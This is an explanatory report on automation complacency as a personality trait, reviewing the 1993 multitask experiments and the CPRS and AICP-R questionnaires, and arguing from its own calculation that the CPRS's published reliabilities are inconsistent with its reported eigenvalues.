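# Automation complacency as a personality trait and the scales that measure it

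## Complacent behaviour and the potential for it

Automation complacency means monitoring an automated system less than the situation requires, so that the operator misses its failures or notices them late. Some people watch such systems less carefully than others. Since 1993 psychologists have treated this difference as a lasting disposition called complacency potential, and have written short questionnaires to measure it. An airline, a control room or a company that assigns staff to check an AI system's output could use these questionnaires if they predict who will stop watching a machine that usually works.

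The term "complacency" comes from aviation. NASA's incident-reporting system had a code for it by 1976, and the researcher Earl Wiener described it in 1981 as a state with a "low index of suspicion". Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman (1993), in *Automation-Induced "Complacency"*, recount a typical report in which a captain entered a new cruise altitude into the flight computer, and this deleted an altitude restriction on the descent. The crew noticed only as the aircraft was about to cross the point where the restriction applied 1,000 feet too high. The captain attributed this to the crew's confidence in the computer.

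Many researchers now use a definition from a 2010 review by Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey. Merritt, Ako-Brew and colleagues (2019), in *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, restate its three features: a person is monitoring an automated system, the person checks it less often than some optimal or normative rate, and this leads to a performance failure. The failure may be a missed malfunction, a slow response, or going along with the system when it is wrong. Merritt and colleagues note that the third feature makes the definition circular, because it includes the outcome that complacency is supposed to explain. Under this definition, an operator who ignores the display all afternoon is not complacent if no fault occurs. Some researchers avoid the circularity by comparing how often people check with how often they should, but this requires knowing the right rate.

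### The multitask experiment

Much of the later research builds on a laboratory demonstration by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*. Across two experiments, forty people each completed four 30-minute sessions of a flight simulation on a desktop computer. In the main version, they used a joystick to keep a moving target centred (tracking) and switched pumps by hand to hold two fuel tanks at the right level. At the same time, the computer monitored the engines for them, but imperfectly.

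An earlier technical report from the group, *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992), describes the procedure for what appears to be the same multitask experiment, with 24 participants. The monitoring display had four gauges whose pointers wobbled around a central position. Sixteen times in every ten-minute block, unpredictably, the midpoint of one pointer's wobble drifted off centre. Usually the automation detected the fault, lit a red warning and corrected it within four seconds. When the automation failed, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the participant had ten seconds to notice the pointer and press the right key before the fault cleared by itself.

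In the constant-reliability condition, the automation caught 14 of 16 malfunctions (87.5%) in every block for half of the participants and 9 of 16 (56.25%) for the other half. In the variable-reliability condition, it alternated between those two levels every ten minutes. The 2010 review gives the lower level as 52%, which must be an error because no whole number out of 16 comes to 52%. The 1992 report gives the actual count, and Prinzel's (2002) *The Relationship of Self-Efficacy and Complacency in Pilot-Automation Interaction* also gives 56.25%.

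People working with automation of constant reliability detected about 33% of its failures, against about 82% for people working with automation of variable reliability. The two groups did not differ significantly in the first ten minutes, but the gap was clear after about twenty. In the second experiment, where monitoring was the only task, people detected close to 100% of failures, and whether reliability was constant or variable made no difference.

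That last result probably explains why an earlier attempt failed. Prinzel describes a 1989 study by Thackray and Touchstone in which people did a simulated air-traffic-control task with an automated aid that failed twice in two hours. Participants were slower to respond to the first failure but faster to respond to the second, which is not what one would expect from complacent people. Parasuraman and his co-authors attributed this to the short session and to the participants having only one task.

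To explain why constancy should matter more than reliability, the group borrowed the psychologist Ellen Langer's idea of "premature cognitive commitment", in which people form an impression of a thing when they first meet it and never reconsider if it keeps turning up in the same way. On this account, automation that behaves the same in every block encourages a fixed opinion early on, unlike automation that is good for ten minutes and poor for the next ten.

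The details in the 1992 report rule out several simpler explanations for the variable group's better monitoring. The two groups had similar reaction times, so the variable group did not trade speed for accuracy. Its tracking and fuel management were no worse, so it had not simply shifted effort from those tasks to monitoring. Both groups had monitored equally well by hand in practice. When the experimenters switched the automation off for the last twenty minutes, the constant group improved but still did not catch up.

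More surprisingly, people whose automation consistently missed seven malfunctions in sixteen did no better than people whose automation missed two. This affects what should count as complacency, because looking away from a machine that rarely errs can be a sensible use of limited attention, as the 2010 review points out, but that hardly justifies ignoring one that misses nearly half the malfunctions. The comparison is weak, though, because it splits one group of a 24-person experiment in two, so only a very large difference would have shown up.

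Some of the neglect may have been obedience. The experimenters told participants to concentrate on tracking and fuel because the computer would handle the monitoring, but also said that the automation was not fully reliable and that participants had to catch whatever it missed. Everyone heard the same instructions, so the instructions cannot explain the gap between the groups. The experiment also recorded detections and reaction times but not where people looked, so it showed directly that performance failed, but the lack of monitoring had to be inferred. A 1997 follow-up that Prinzel describes moved the gauges to the centre of the screen and found the same pattern, so the gauges' position was not the cause.

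Participants in the main experiment were not pilots. A Navy report edited by Morrison (1993), *The Adaptive Function allocation for Intelligent Cockpits (AFAIC) program*, includes a small comparison of pilots and non-pilots from the same laboratory. Non-pilots caught over 75% of malfunctions when they monitored by hand and about 32% when they were backing up the automation. Eight experienced pilots went from about 70% to about 55%. The pilots' decline was much smaller, but with only eight of them, the size of the difference is very uncertain.

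### Potential and behaviour

These results describe groups and leave aside how individuals differed within the experiment. They show that a situation can make ordinary people miss things, whether or not some people are more prone to this than others. Singh and colleagues shifted the focus from situations to individuals in the paper that introduced the first questionnaire in this line of research, the Complacency-Potential Rating Scale (CPRS).

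They separated two things that the aviation literature had run together. Complacent behaviour is what the experiment counted, missing an automation failure or detecting it late. Complacency potential is an attitude, such as overconfidence in automation, that may show itself in behaviour or may not. On their account the attitude might not be enough by itself. It could lead to complacent behaviour only in combination with other conditions, and they listed four:

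- inexperience with the equipment
- high workload, from bad weather, heavy traffic or equipment trouble
- fatigue after poor sleep or a long flight
- poor communication within the crew, or between crew and ground

Their example is a pilot who has skipped certain items on the take-off checklist for years. Nothing has gone wrong, and each uneventful flight strengthens the attitude. It has no consequence until an unchecked item is faulty and the pilot is also, say, overloaded.

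This reasoning is attractive, and it explains why someone can be optimistic about automation for a whole career without an incident. But the four conditions were a proposal, and the group's 1993 experiments tested only workload, by comparing several tasks with one. The results support that condition well. The smaller decline among pilots fits the idea that inexperience matters, though those pilots were experienced at flying rather than at this particular simulation.

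The effect of experience is also unclear. The checklist pilot acquires the potential for complacency through years of routine, yet inexperience with the equipment is supposedly one of the things that turn this potential into behaviour. Both can be true of a veteran who moves to a new aircraft. But for someone who has worked with one system for a decade, the years of routine should make complacent behaviour more likely and familiarity with the equipment should make it less likely, and the theory provides no way to determine which effect is stronger.

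If the potential for complacency turns into complacent behaviour only under certain conditions, questionnaire scores should predict missed failures when people are busy or tired, and little or nothing when they are rested and have one screen to watch. A validation study run under easy conditions could then find no relationship even if the scale were excellent. But a defender of the scale could also explain away any disappointing result by saying afterwards that the conditions were not right. A fair test therefore has to specify beforehand which conditions should turn the potential into behaviour.

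### Terms for judging a questionnaire

A control room might ask its operators to rate ten statements about automation from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), then add up each operator's ratings. The totals must meet several separate conditions before anyone acts on them.

The score should reflect a trait, a disposition that differs between people and stays much the same over time and across situations. An operator with such a trait might check the automation less than colleagues do, year after year and on different equipment. A state changes with the moment, the task and the system, as when an operator misses an alarm at four in the morning after a double shift. A single missed alarm is not enough to tell whether the cause was a trait or a state.

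Internal consistency is how far the items vary together. The usual measure is Cronbach's alpha, with a maximum of 1. If a questionnaire has $k$ items with equal variances and an average correlation of $\bar{r}$ between them, then

$$\alpha = \frac{k\bar{r}}{1 + (k-1)\bar{r}}$$

A correlation, written r, runs from −1 to 1, with 0 for no linear relationship. Ten items with an average correlation of 0.3 give an alpha of 0.81. Twenty items with the same average correlation give 0.90, so a high alpha partly reflects the number of items. Asking the same thing ten times in slightly different words would also raise alpha. Singh and colleagues cite the common rules of thumb that alpha should be at least 0.7 for a measure in early development and at least 0.8 for one in wide use.

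Test-retest reliability is the correlation between the same people's scores on two occasions. If three operators score 20, 25 and 30 in March and 25, 30 and 35 in June, the correlation is 1, even though each score has risen by five points, because the correlation measures whether people keep their positions relative to one another. A trait scale needs high test-retest reliability over a reasonably long interval, but high reliability does not prove that the scale measures a trait, because people may remember their earlier answers or still be working with the same machine.

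Factor analysis looks for groups of items that people tend to answer alike. Five of the ten statements might be about handing work to automation when busy and five about monitoring it. If people who agree with one statement about handing over work tend to agree with the other four, but their answers about monitoring vary independently, the analysis will show two factors, and a single total would combine two different attitudes. An item's loading is the strength of its link to a factor. The method is unreliable with small samples. Merritt and colleagues cite a study in which it recovered the correct structure only 40% of the time with five respondents per item, 60% with ten and 70% with twenty.

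A questionnaire can pass all these tests and still not predict who will miss a failure. It also needs criterion validity, which is how well the score predicts the behaviour it is meant to predict. To check this, the control room could give operators the questionnaire, put them through a simulation the next day, and correlate their scores with the number of automation failures each one catches. If a high score means high potential for complacency, the correlation should be negative. A correlation of −0.4 would be respectable for a short questionnaire. Assuming roughly bell-shaped distributions, about 63% of the operators in the upper half on the questionnaire would then fall in the worse half on detection, compared with 50% by chance.

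The count of failures caught must also be dependable. Singh et al. (1993), in *Individual-Differences in Monitoring Failures of Automation*, put 24 non-pilots through the same kind of simulation and used the detection rate as the behaviour to predict. Under the schedule in the 1992 report, a participant whose automation was a constant 87.5% reliable met two failures per block, or twenty before the final shutdown. Someone with a true detection rate of one in three could easily catch anywhere from three to eleven of those twenty by chance. Even a flawless questionnaire would therefore correlate with this count at well below 1.

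## Deciding what the score should stand for

Suppose one control room operator scores 38 out of 50 on a complacency questionnaire and a colleague scores 24. The difference might reflect opinions about automation that each formed through early experience, a general tendency to watch machines closely or loosely, or the track record of the particular system they supervise. It might also reveal very little about either operator, if how closely people monitor depends mostly on the job. Researchers have defended all four readings. A user needs to settle on one before choosing a questionnaire, because each leads to different expectations about whether the scores will still hold next year, whether they will carry over to a new system and whether training should change them.

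### An attitude learned from experience

Singh and colleagues called complacency potential an attitude. They followed the social psychologists Icek Ajzen and Martin Fishbein in defining an attitude as a personal disposition, which everyone has to some degree, to react favourably or unfavourably to things. Singh and colleagues held that people acquire the attitude in one context and carry it into others, although the word "disposition" suggests a trait. In their 2010 review, Parasuraman and Manzey read the proposal as describing an attitude rather than an enduring trait. That seems right, since the argument doesn't require the attitude to be permanent.

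People might learn complacency through premature cognitive commitment, which means forming a first impression and not reconsidering it. The group also used this idea to explain the multitask results. In Langer's account, people accept the impression uncritically because little seems to depend on it at first, and most keep it even when the device later matters a great deal. A pilot might first use an autopilot on quiet training flights, conclude that it can be left alone, and still rely on that conclusion years later during a complicated descent. Langer thought that routine, repetition and extremes of workload encourage such commitments, and Singh and colleagues point out that an automated cockpit can have all three.

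This view is appealing because it explains where complacency potential comes from and suggests what to do about it. If it comes mostly from first impressions, the best time to show people a failure is during their first hours with a system. A lecture five years later would have to change an impression they no longer notice having.

The attitude should last for months or years as long as a person's experience stays much the same, but it could change abruptly. Singh and colleagues cite the trust researcher Bonnie Muir, who suggested that trust affects which functions a person hands to a machine, and that this choice affects how stable the trust is. For example, someone who distrusts a machine and does the work by hand gets little evidence that might change their mind. Muir also thought that people do not easily regain trust in a machine after it fails.

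Singh and colleagues describe a 1989 model by Victor Riley in which pilots who have more confidence in themselves than trust in the automation prefer manual control, especially in risky situations. But under high workload, they may rely on the automation however little they trust it. If so, scepticism gives only limited protection, and some people with low complacency scores will still miss failures when they are busy.

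Langer's mechanism also fits poorly with the questionnaire that Singh and colleagues built. A premature commitment concerns a particular device that someone met in a particular context, but they asked students about everyday devices, such as cash machines, to study a problem that worried them mainly in cockpits. Someone's opinion of cash machines helps predict how they will treat an autopilot only if attitudes spread from one device to another. Singh and colleagues knew that this was an open question and called for studies of other groups of people and a wider range of systems.

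### A general tendency across situations

The Automation-Induced Complacency Potential-Revised scale (AICP-R), a ten-item questionnaire from 2019, is based on a broader idea of complacency potential as a general tendency to be complacent across a wide variety of situations. Its developers expect this tendency to be related to trust but distinct from it, because someone can distrust a machine and still neglect it when other work is pressing. On this view, an operator who seldom checks the pump controller at work probably also pays little attention to the cruise control on the drive home.

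If such a tendency exists, measuring it would be useful, because one short questionnaire could help predict how a person will treat a machine that the employer has not yet bought. Generic wording is also practical, since questions about specific devices go out of date and people who have never used a device can only guess at their answers. The developers also suggest a possible biological basis. Activity in the brain's default-mode network accompanies lapses in sustained attention, and if some people have chronically more of it, they might watch any machine less carefully. This is speculation, but it shows how a tendency could be general without depending on opinions about technology.

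A general measure should predict general patterns better than it predicts single events. Ajzen and Fishbein argued that an attitude predicts behaviour best when the two match in scope. So a general complacency score might relate quite well to how someone monitors six systems over a year, but poorly to whether they catch one fault on one afternoon.

The developers acknowledge that nobody had tested whether complacency potential spans different technologies. They propose asking the same people about several specific technologies, then comparing how much scores differ between people with how much they differ within each person. They also suggest that some people may be consistent across technologies, while other people are complacent with some technologies and careful with others.

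A simple model shows how much depends on the result. Suppose a person's tendency towards a particular system is the sum of a general part, with variance $\sigma_g^2$ across people, and an independent part peculiar to that person and that system, with variance $\sigma_s^2$. Leaving measurement error aside, people's tendencies towards any two systems will correlate at

$$\rho = \frac{\sigma_g^2}{\sigma_g^2 + \sigma_s^2}$$

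and a perfect measure of the general part will correlate with the tendency towards any one system at $\sqrt{\rho}$. If $\rho$ is 0.8, this ceiling is 0.89, and a general questionnaire loses little. If $\rho$ is 0.2, the ceiling is 0.45. Error in the questionnaire and in the count of missed failures would lower the observed correlation further.

If the score stands for a general tendency, it should stay much the same when a person changes job or equipment. A heavy workload should not change the score but should make its effects easier to see. Training might change people's behaviour without changing their inclinations. The developers mention situation strength, the degree to which a situation has clear scripts or norms for behaviour. If the rules require everyone to sign off a reading every ten minutes, careful and careless operators may check equally often, and their scores will not predict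 much.

### A tendency towards one system

In their 2010 review, Parasuraman and Manzey propose a model they call integrated because it covers both poor monitoring and the related tendency to follow automated advice too readily. They keep the term complacency potential but define it as a tendency to be less attentive when working with a specific automated system. The same operator's potential can therefore be high with one system and low with another.

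Complacency potential depends partly on the system, through how much of the job it takes over, how reliable it is and how consistent that reliability is. It also depends on the person, including their attitudes to technology, personality and past experience. If the potential is specific to a system, the CPRS, as a questionnaire about attitudes to automation, measures one of its causes rather than the potential itself.

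An operator at a water-treatment plant, for example, may oversee a controller that doses the chlorine. The controller has worked well for months and the operator likes automation in general, so the operator's potential for complacency is high. Whether it affects attention depends on the task and on the operator's condition at the time. When the operator has other jobs to do, or is at the end of a tiring shift, they start to favour other work over the controller. This attentional bias may mean looking at the chlorine readings less often, or looking at them without taking them in. Either way, the operator loses track of what the controller is doing, which researchers call a loss of situation awareness.

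Nothing has visibly gone wrong so far, and nothing will if the controller is dosing correctly. If the dosing is wrong, the operator may fail to act because no alarm sounded (an error of omission) or follow a wrong recommendation (an error of commission).

When inattention has no bad consequences, the operator learns that it is safe, which raises the potential for complacency. Parasuraman and Manzey compare this to "learned carelessness", a term from research on workplace safety. Less attention leads to more apparently safe shifts, which lead to even less attention. Aerossurance's *Complacency* describes a railway incident with the same pattern, though without automation. In May 2015, a track team near Doncaster walked back from its work site without having the line blocked to trains, and nothing happened. The team assumed that it could do the same after lunch, and had a near miss.

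The model's other feedback loop works in the opposite direction: when the operator experiences a failure, trust falls, and complacency potential falls with it. But this happens only if the operator finds out about the failure. In the multitask experiment, a fault that a participant missed cleared itself after ten seconds, so at the time the participant couldn't tell a miss from a period without faults. The loop also operates less often when failures are rare. If the chlorine controller fails once in 200 shifts and the operator notices half of the failures, about 399 shifts will encourage inattention for every one that discourages it.

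This model fits the laboratory results better than a purely personal disposition does. A lasting difference between individuals cannot by itself explain why constant automation led to worse monitoring than variable automation within about twenty minutes. However, the model has so many inputs that it can accommodate almost any result after the fact. Its predictions about change over time are more specific. Scores should drift upwards during trouble-free use and drop after people notice a failure or practise with simulated failures. Scores for different systems should agree only modestly, to the extent that the same personal influences affect them all.

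A recent experiment with an AI adviser offers a partial test. As the University of Nottingham's *(Over)Trusting AI Recommendations* summarises it, 90 people solved traffic-route problems using AI recommendations, which came with reasons for one group and without them for the other. Giving reasons lowered people's potential for complacency in using the system to lighten their workload, but not their potential to neglect monitoring. If the two groups contained a similar mix of people, the difference on workload came from the system, as Parasuraman and Manzey would expect. The monitoring result could mean that neglect of monitoring is a more general tendency, but with about 45 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed an effect smaller than moderate.

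### Objections to locating complacency in the person

Some critics doubt that there is a personal property here to measure. Dekker and Hollnagel (2004), in *Human factors and folk models*, used complacency as their main example of a popular label that passes for an explanation. They argued that such labels replace one broad term with another instead of breaking it into measurable parts, cannot be refuted by evidence, and are applied far too widely. SKYbrary's aviation-safety article *Complacency* (2024) lists "overconfidence" and "self-satisfaction" among the substitutes for "complacency". Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens replied in 2008 that researchers can measure situation awareness, mental workload and trust through behaviour, physiology and self-report, and can test claims about them. Their reply does not address complacency, though it is a good defence of those three concepts.

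Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki argued in 2000 that checking a reliable machine only occasionally can be rational, and that even an ideal monitor will then miss some faults. Aerossurance quotes their warning that "to claim that behaviour is complacent is to blame the operator" for what may be poor design. One response is to calculate the best way to divide attention and compare people's monitoring with it, as *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* did for a flight simulation. People with constant, highly reliable automation monitored less efficiently than others, which looks like complacency, but their efficiency rose over time, when growing complacency should have lowered it.

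If these critics are right, how closely people monitor a machine should depend on the job. People should check more when the consequences of missing a fault become more serious or when they learn that the machine fails more often than they thought, and individual differences should be small by comparison. A high score would mostly indicate that someone works with dependable equipment or has too much else to do. Hollnagel and Dekker (2024), in *The ironies of human factors*, still object to the widely shared view of people as components of work systems, and a questionnaire for finding inattentive operators would be a fair example of that view.

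### Comparing the predictions

The holders of these views did not spell out all of their implications, so some entries in the table below are inferences.

| What the score reflects | Over several months | Across different systems | Under high workload | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A learned attitude | Steady while experience stays the same; may change after a bad failure | Agrees if attitudes spread between devices | Score unchanged, but more likely to show in behaviour | Changes most if people see failures early |
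| A general tendency | Steady, even after a change of job | Agrees closely | Score unchanged, but differences between people easier to see | Behaviour may change; score changes little |
| A tendency towards one system | Rises with trouble-free use; falls after noticed failures | Agrees modestly | Score largely unchanged, but attention shifts to other tasks | Falls after practice with failures |
| Mainly the situation | Changes with the job and equipment | Agrees only where the jobs are alike | Nearly everyone monitors less | Monitoring changes if people learn the real risks |

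The workload column is the least useful for deciding between the views. All of the person-based views allow high scorers to miss more failures when busy, so finding this would show that the questionnaire measures something relevant, but not what it measures. Stable scores over a few months are also ambiguous if everyone kept using the same equipment. Following people who move to a different system, or asking people about several systems at once, would be more informative. The ranking of people should stay much the same across systems if the tendency is general, and change noticeably if it is system-specific.

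### Wording and timing of the questionnaire

A small change of wording can change what a score represents, as some invented examples show. To measure an attitude, a researcher might ask people whether they agree that "automated systems usually do the job better than people". To measure a general tendency, the statement could be "when I am busy, I leave automated systems to run without checking them". To ask about one system, the plant could replace "automated systems" with "the chlorine controller". An operator could truthfully agree with the general statement and disagree with the one about chlorine, because chlorine is dangerous.

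For this reason, a plant that inserts the name of its own system into a published general questionnaire should treat the result as a new instrument. The published figures for internal consistency and test-retest reliability came from people answering different questions. The figures for the new version may be similar, but someone has to measure them.

The timing of measurement should also depend on what the score stands for. For a general tendency, one administration is enough in principle, though a second is needed to confirm that the scores last. An attitude is worth measuring again after training or a serious failure. A tendency towards one system requires a series of measurements, perhaps at the end of training, after a month of normal use and after the first fault that operators notice. If the supplier of an AI system changes the underlying model every few months, it may be unclear when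 the overseers' old scores stop applying.

If the plant measures operators repeatedly, it should track the average score as well as the test-retest correlation, because the correlation would not reveal a rise that all the operators shared. A drawback of repetition is that regularly asking people whether they check the controller may prompt them to check it more.

A user who accepts the critics' view might skip the questionnaire, record how often operators open the relevant display, and compare the results across shifts, workloads and screen designs. Otherwise, the right version of the questionnaire depends on the decision it will inform. A plant that will replace its controller next year gains little from scores that concern only the current one. A general score is a poor way to find out whether staff have begun to neglect the current controller, because a good measure of a lasting tendency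 should hardly change when they do.

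## The 1993 scale: items, scoring and reported statistics

Most research on complacency potential has used the CPRS, which measures how favourably people view cash machines, medical scanners, cruise control and other automation that was familiar around 1990. The questionnaire is easy to answer and score. Its published statistics look excellent, but they contradict one another, and a 2019 re-test produced much weaker ones.

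### Choosing the statements

Singh and colleagues began with 100 general statements about the benefits and possible drawbacks of automation. They took ideas from aviation incident reports, existing questionnaires about attitudes to computers, and conversations with engineers and psychologists who knew about the complacency problem. Four readers familiar with the incident reports then chose 20 statements for their face validity, meaning that the statements looked to them like reasonable measures of complacency. Four of the 20 were unscored fillers for checking whether people answered conscientiously.

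After a trial with ten volunteers, 139 undergraduates at the Catholic University of America completed the questionnaire for course credit. Their average age was about 20, and none were pilots. Singh and colleagues warned that most of the students had little experience of computers or work, so the results might not apply to people who operate automated systems for a living.

The group was still developing its laboratory measures of complacent behaviour, so the readers could not choose statements by how well they predicted missed failures. Their choice depended on expert opinion about which attitudes make people complacent. If that opinion was wrong, the scale might measure something harmless, such as enthusiasm for gadgets.

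### What the statements ask

A factor analysis of the students' answers sorted the 16 scored statements into five groups.

| Factor | Scored statements | What they are about |
|---|---|---|
| General | 4 | Using automated devices often; saving time with cash machines; two others that the article does not quote |
| Confidence | 4 | Medical scanners; savings from medical automation; computer-aided surgery; automatic landing systems |
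| Reliance | 3 | Cash machines as a protection against fraud; automation in aviation and banking; cruise control |
| Trust | 3 | Library searches; shopping by computer; electronic bank transfers |
| Safety | 2 | Depositing money at a cash machine; recording a television programme |

One of the safety statements is "I feel safer depositing my money at an ATM than with a human teller". The other describes having to record a programme for a class assignment, and respondents rate the answer "I would use the automatic programming facility on my VCR". One of the trust statements is that, for finding things in a library, "manually sorting through card catalogues is more reliable than computer-aided searches".

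The statements are less clearly divided than the factor names suggest, and someone who saw them without their labels would probably struggle to sort them the same way. A statement about whether cash machines prevent fraud counts as reliance, one about whether electronic transfers have made banking safer counts as trust, and one about whether it feels safer to deposit money at a cash machine counts as safety.

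None of the 14 known statements is about whether people check what automation is doing. The closest is about a driver who has set the cruise control below the speed limit but still worries, when passing a police radar trap, that it may not be working. Singh and colleagues interpreted high scores on the confidence factor as overconfidence, but agreeing that CT scans give very reliable diagnoses is not overconfident if they do. To identify overconfidence, a researcher would have to compare people's opinions of a device with its error rate, and the CPRS doesn't include this comparison. An engineer who knows exactly how often an automatic landing system fails, and watches it accordingly, could still score high.

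The article prints all 12 statements from the confidence, reliance, trust and safety factors, and quotes two of the four general ones in passing. It leaves out the other two general statements and all the fillers, so nobody can rebuild the original questionnaire from it. The developers of the AICP-R could not obtain the missing statements and used only the 12. One advantage is that these cover only the factors that Singh and colleagues regarded as components of complacency. Singh and colleagues regarded the general factor as a measure of attitudes to automation at large, but its four statements still make up a quarter of their total score.

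### Scoring a completed questionnaire

Respondents rate each statement from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). If the statement favours automation, the rating is the score. For unfavourable statements, the scorer subtracts the rating from 6, so strong disagreement scores 5. The 16 scores add up to a total between 16 and 80, and a higher total is supposed to mean more complacency potential.

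Suppose 14 of the 16 statements are favourable, and a trainee operator strongly agrees with one of them, agrees with twelve and is neutral about one. These ratings add up to 5 + 48 + 3 = 56 points. The trainee strongly disagrees with the statement about worrying near a radar trap (a rating of 1) and disagrees that card catalogues are more reliable (a rating of 2). These two ratings are reversed to 5 and 4, which brings the total to 65.

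The students averaged 57.69, with a standard deviation of 6.09, and their totals ranged from 40 to 75. If the totals were roughly normally distributed, the trainee's 65 is higher than about 88% of them. A scorer who forgot to reverse the two unfavourable statements would get 59, barely above average.

Singh and colleagues set no cut-off for a worrying score, and an average from 139 students in Washington is a poor standard for judging control room staff. Some researchers have instead split their own participants at the median. *Nothing Can Go Wrong* (Gawron, 2019) describes a 2001 NASA study that did this with 40 undergraduates. A person with a total of 58 could then count as high in one group and low in another.

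Gawron also reports that the NASA study reversed the answer scale, from 1 for strong agreement to 5 for strong disagreement. If nobody corrects for this, the trainee's total becomes 96 − 65 = 31, and the most enthusiastic people appear to be the least complacent. The developers of the AICP-R describe the same reversed labels in their 2019 re-test of the CPRS. However, the CPRS scores in that study rose with people's propensity to trust machines, so the developers must have either reversed the scores before the analysis or described the labels wrongly. Comparing studies therefore requires checking the scoring direction first, because a mistake would reverse the sign of a correlation.

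Totals from different versions are not comparable either. In the 2019 re-test, people averaged 3.56 per statement, close to the students' 3.61. Over 12 statements, that makes a total of about 43, which on the 16-statement version would have put someone in the bottom 1% of the students. Averages per statement avoid this problem, provided that people would answer the missing statements much as they answer the rest.

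Singh and colleagues say they included parallel positive and negative statements, but 12 of the 14 known statements are favourable, so at most four of the 16 can be unfavourable. This is a problem because some people tend to agree with any statement in a questionnaire. A respondent who ticked "agree" 16 times without reading the statements would score between 56 and 60, depending on the two unknown statements, and the students' average score was 57.69. The fillers might have exposed such respondents, but the article does not describe how careless answers to them were handled.

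### The published factors and reliabilities

The five factors had eigenvalues of 3.05, 1.76, 1.44, 1.21 and 1.05, and together accounted for 53.2% of the variance in people's answers. An eigenvalue measures how much of that variance a factor captures. Singh and colleagues kept factors with eigenvalues above 1, and assigned a statement to a factor if its loading was at least 0.3. Both rules are lenient, especially for a sample of 139 people.

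They reported an alpha of 0.97 for the general factor, 0.82 for confidence, 0.85 for reliance, 0.89 for trust and 0.95 for safety. For the whole questionnaire, they reported an alpha of 0.90 and a correlation of 0.87 between scores three months apart. The abstract has these last two figures the other way round, but the body twice gives 0.90 as the internal consistency, so the abstract is probably wrong.

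A 1992 conference paper had already reported on the same 139 students and on a second sample, of 175 Drexel University undergraduates, that the 1993 article does not mention. Gawron summarises the second sample's results as similar to the first's, and the conference paper's abstract mentions five factors with high alphas. Two samples are stronger evidence than one, though both consisted of American students who answered at about the same time.

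Singh and colleagues took the high alphas as further confirmation that the statements within each factor belonged together, but alpha can't show that. Sijtsma (2009) argued that alpha is unrelated to the internal structure of a test. For example, a 16-item questionnaire could have eight questions about banking and eight about aircraft. If the items within each set correlate at 0.6 and the two sets are uncorrelated, alpha for the whole questionnaire is still 0.86.

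### Checking the alphas against the eigenvalues

A more basic problem is that these alphas are impossible given the eigenvalues. The calculation below is this report's own and uses only the figures in the 1993 article.

This kind of analysis first rescales the answers so that each statement has a variance of 1, which gives the 16 statements a total variance of 16. It then finds the weighted combination of statements that has the largest variance, with the squares of the weights adding up to 1. That variance is the largest eigenvalue. It would be 1 if people's answers to different statements were unrelated, and 16 if everyone's answer to one statement perfectly predicted their answers to all the others. The reported value is 3.05, about as much variance as three statements have in total.

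The next step is to give all 16 statements the same weight. If their average correlation is $\bar{r}$, this combination captures $1 + 15\bar{r}$ units. It can't capture more than the best combination does, so

$$1 + 15\bar{r} \le 3.05$$

and the average correlation between statements is at most about 0.137. Putting this into the formula for alpha gives

$$\alpha \le \frac{16 \times 0.137}{1 + 15 \times 0.137} \approx 0.72$$

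For any questionnaire with $k$ items and a largest eigenvalue of $L$, the same reasoning gives a ceiling of

$$\alpha \le \frac{k}{k-1}\left(1 - \frac{1}{L}\right)$$

This ceiling is called coefficient theta, after a 1974 chapter by David Armor that Singh and colleagues cite for a different point about alpha. An alpha of 0.90 would require a largest eigenvalue of at least 6.4, more than twice the reported one. Even if alpha was 0.87, as the abstract reports, it is well above the ceiling.

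The ceiling applies to both versions of alpha. As *The Relationship Between Unstandardized and Standardized Alpha, True Reliability* explains, popular statistics programs print one version calculated from the correlations between items and another from their covariances, which also depend on how widely the answers to each item are spread. Cortina (1993) gives the covariance version as the square of the number of items, times the average covariance between items, divided by the sum of all the variances and covariances. A total of the raw ratings gives more weight to items with more varied answers, but it can't exceed the ceiling, which is set by the best possible weights.

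The alphas for the separate factors are even harder to accept. With four statements, an alpha of 0.97 requires an average correlation of 0.89. So students' answers to "I often use automated devices" would have to correlate almost perfectly with their opinions about whether cash machines save time. Analysed alone, those four statements would have a largest eigenvalue of at least 3.67. The largest eigenvalue for all 16 statements can't be smaller than that, because the best combination could give the other 12 a weight of zero, but it was 3.05.

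The table shows the average correlation that each published alpha implies, next to the results of the 2019 re-test. The calculation assumes that the statements within a factor have equal variances.

| Factor | Alpha in 1993 | Average correlation required | Alpha in 2019 | Average correlation required |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | 0.97 | 0.89 | Not tested | – |
| Confidence | 0.82 | 0.53 | 0.71 | 0.38 |
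| Reliance | 0.85 | 0.65 | 0.39 | 0.18 |
| Trust | 0.89 | 0.73 | 0.38 | 0.17 |
| Safety | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.34 | 0.20 |

The alphas and eigenvalues reported in 1993 are inconsistent, and a single misprint would not explain the mismatch. No statement belongs to two factors, so the minimum variance required for each alpha can be added up. The five alphas together require at least 12.9 of the 16 units of variance, but the five reported eigenvalues sum to 8.51. Even without the general factor, the other four alphas require about 9.3 units, more than all five eigenvalues combined.

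Singh and colleagues rotated the factors after extracting them, a standard step that redistributes the variance among factors to make them easier to interpret. The printed eigenvalues may also be the values after rotation. If so, the largest eigenvalue before rotation could have been as high as 4.51, since their rule required the other four to exceed 1. The overall alpha could then be at most 0.83, still below both 0.87 and 0.90. The total of 8.51 would not change, so the factor alphas would remain impossible.

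A mistake in reversing the unfavourable statements can't be the cause either, because reversing a statement changes the sign of its correlations but leaves the eigenvalues unchanged. The calculation assumes that the alphas and eigenvalues came from the same people's answers, as the article implies.

The alphas seem more likely to be wrong than the eigenvalues. Dividing 3.05 by 16 gives 19.1%, the share of variance reported for the first factor, and the other percentages also agree to within rounding. (The article says that the analysis covered all 20 statements, but the percentages work only for 16.) The eigenvalues are therefore unlikely to be typing errors. The high alphas in the second sample do not show that the first ones are correct, since the group could have calculated both in the same way. Nobody can say where the error is without the raw data, which are not available.

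Singh and colleagues also reported in the article that each statement correlated above 0.98 with the total score, which looks wrong for a similar reason. If that were true, one statement would do nearly as well as all 16. The largest eigenvalue is 3.05, so the average of those correlations can't be above 0.44, the square root of 3.05/16.

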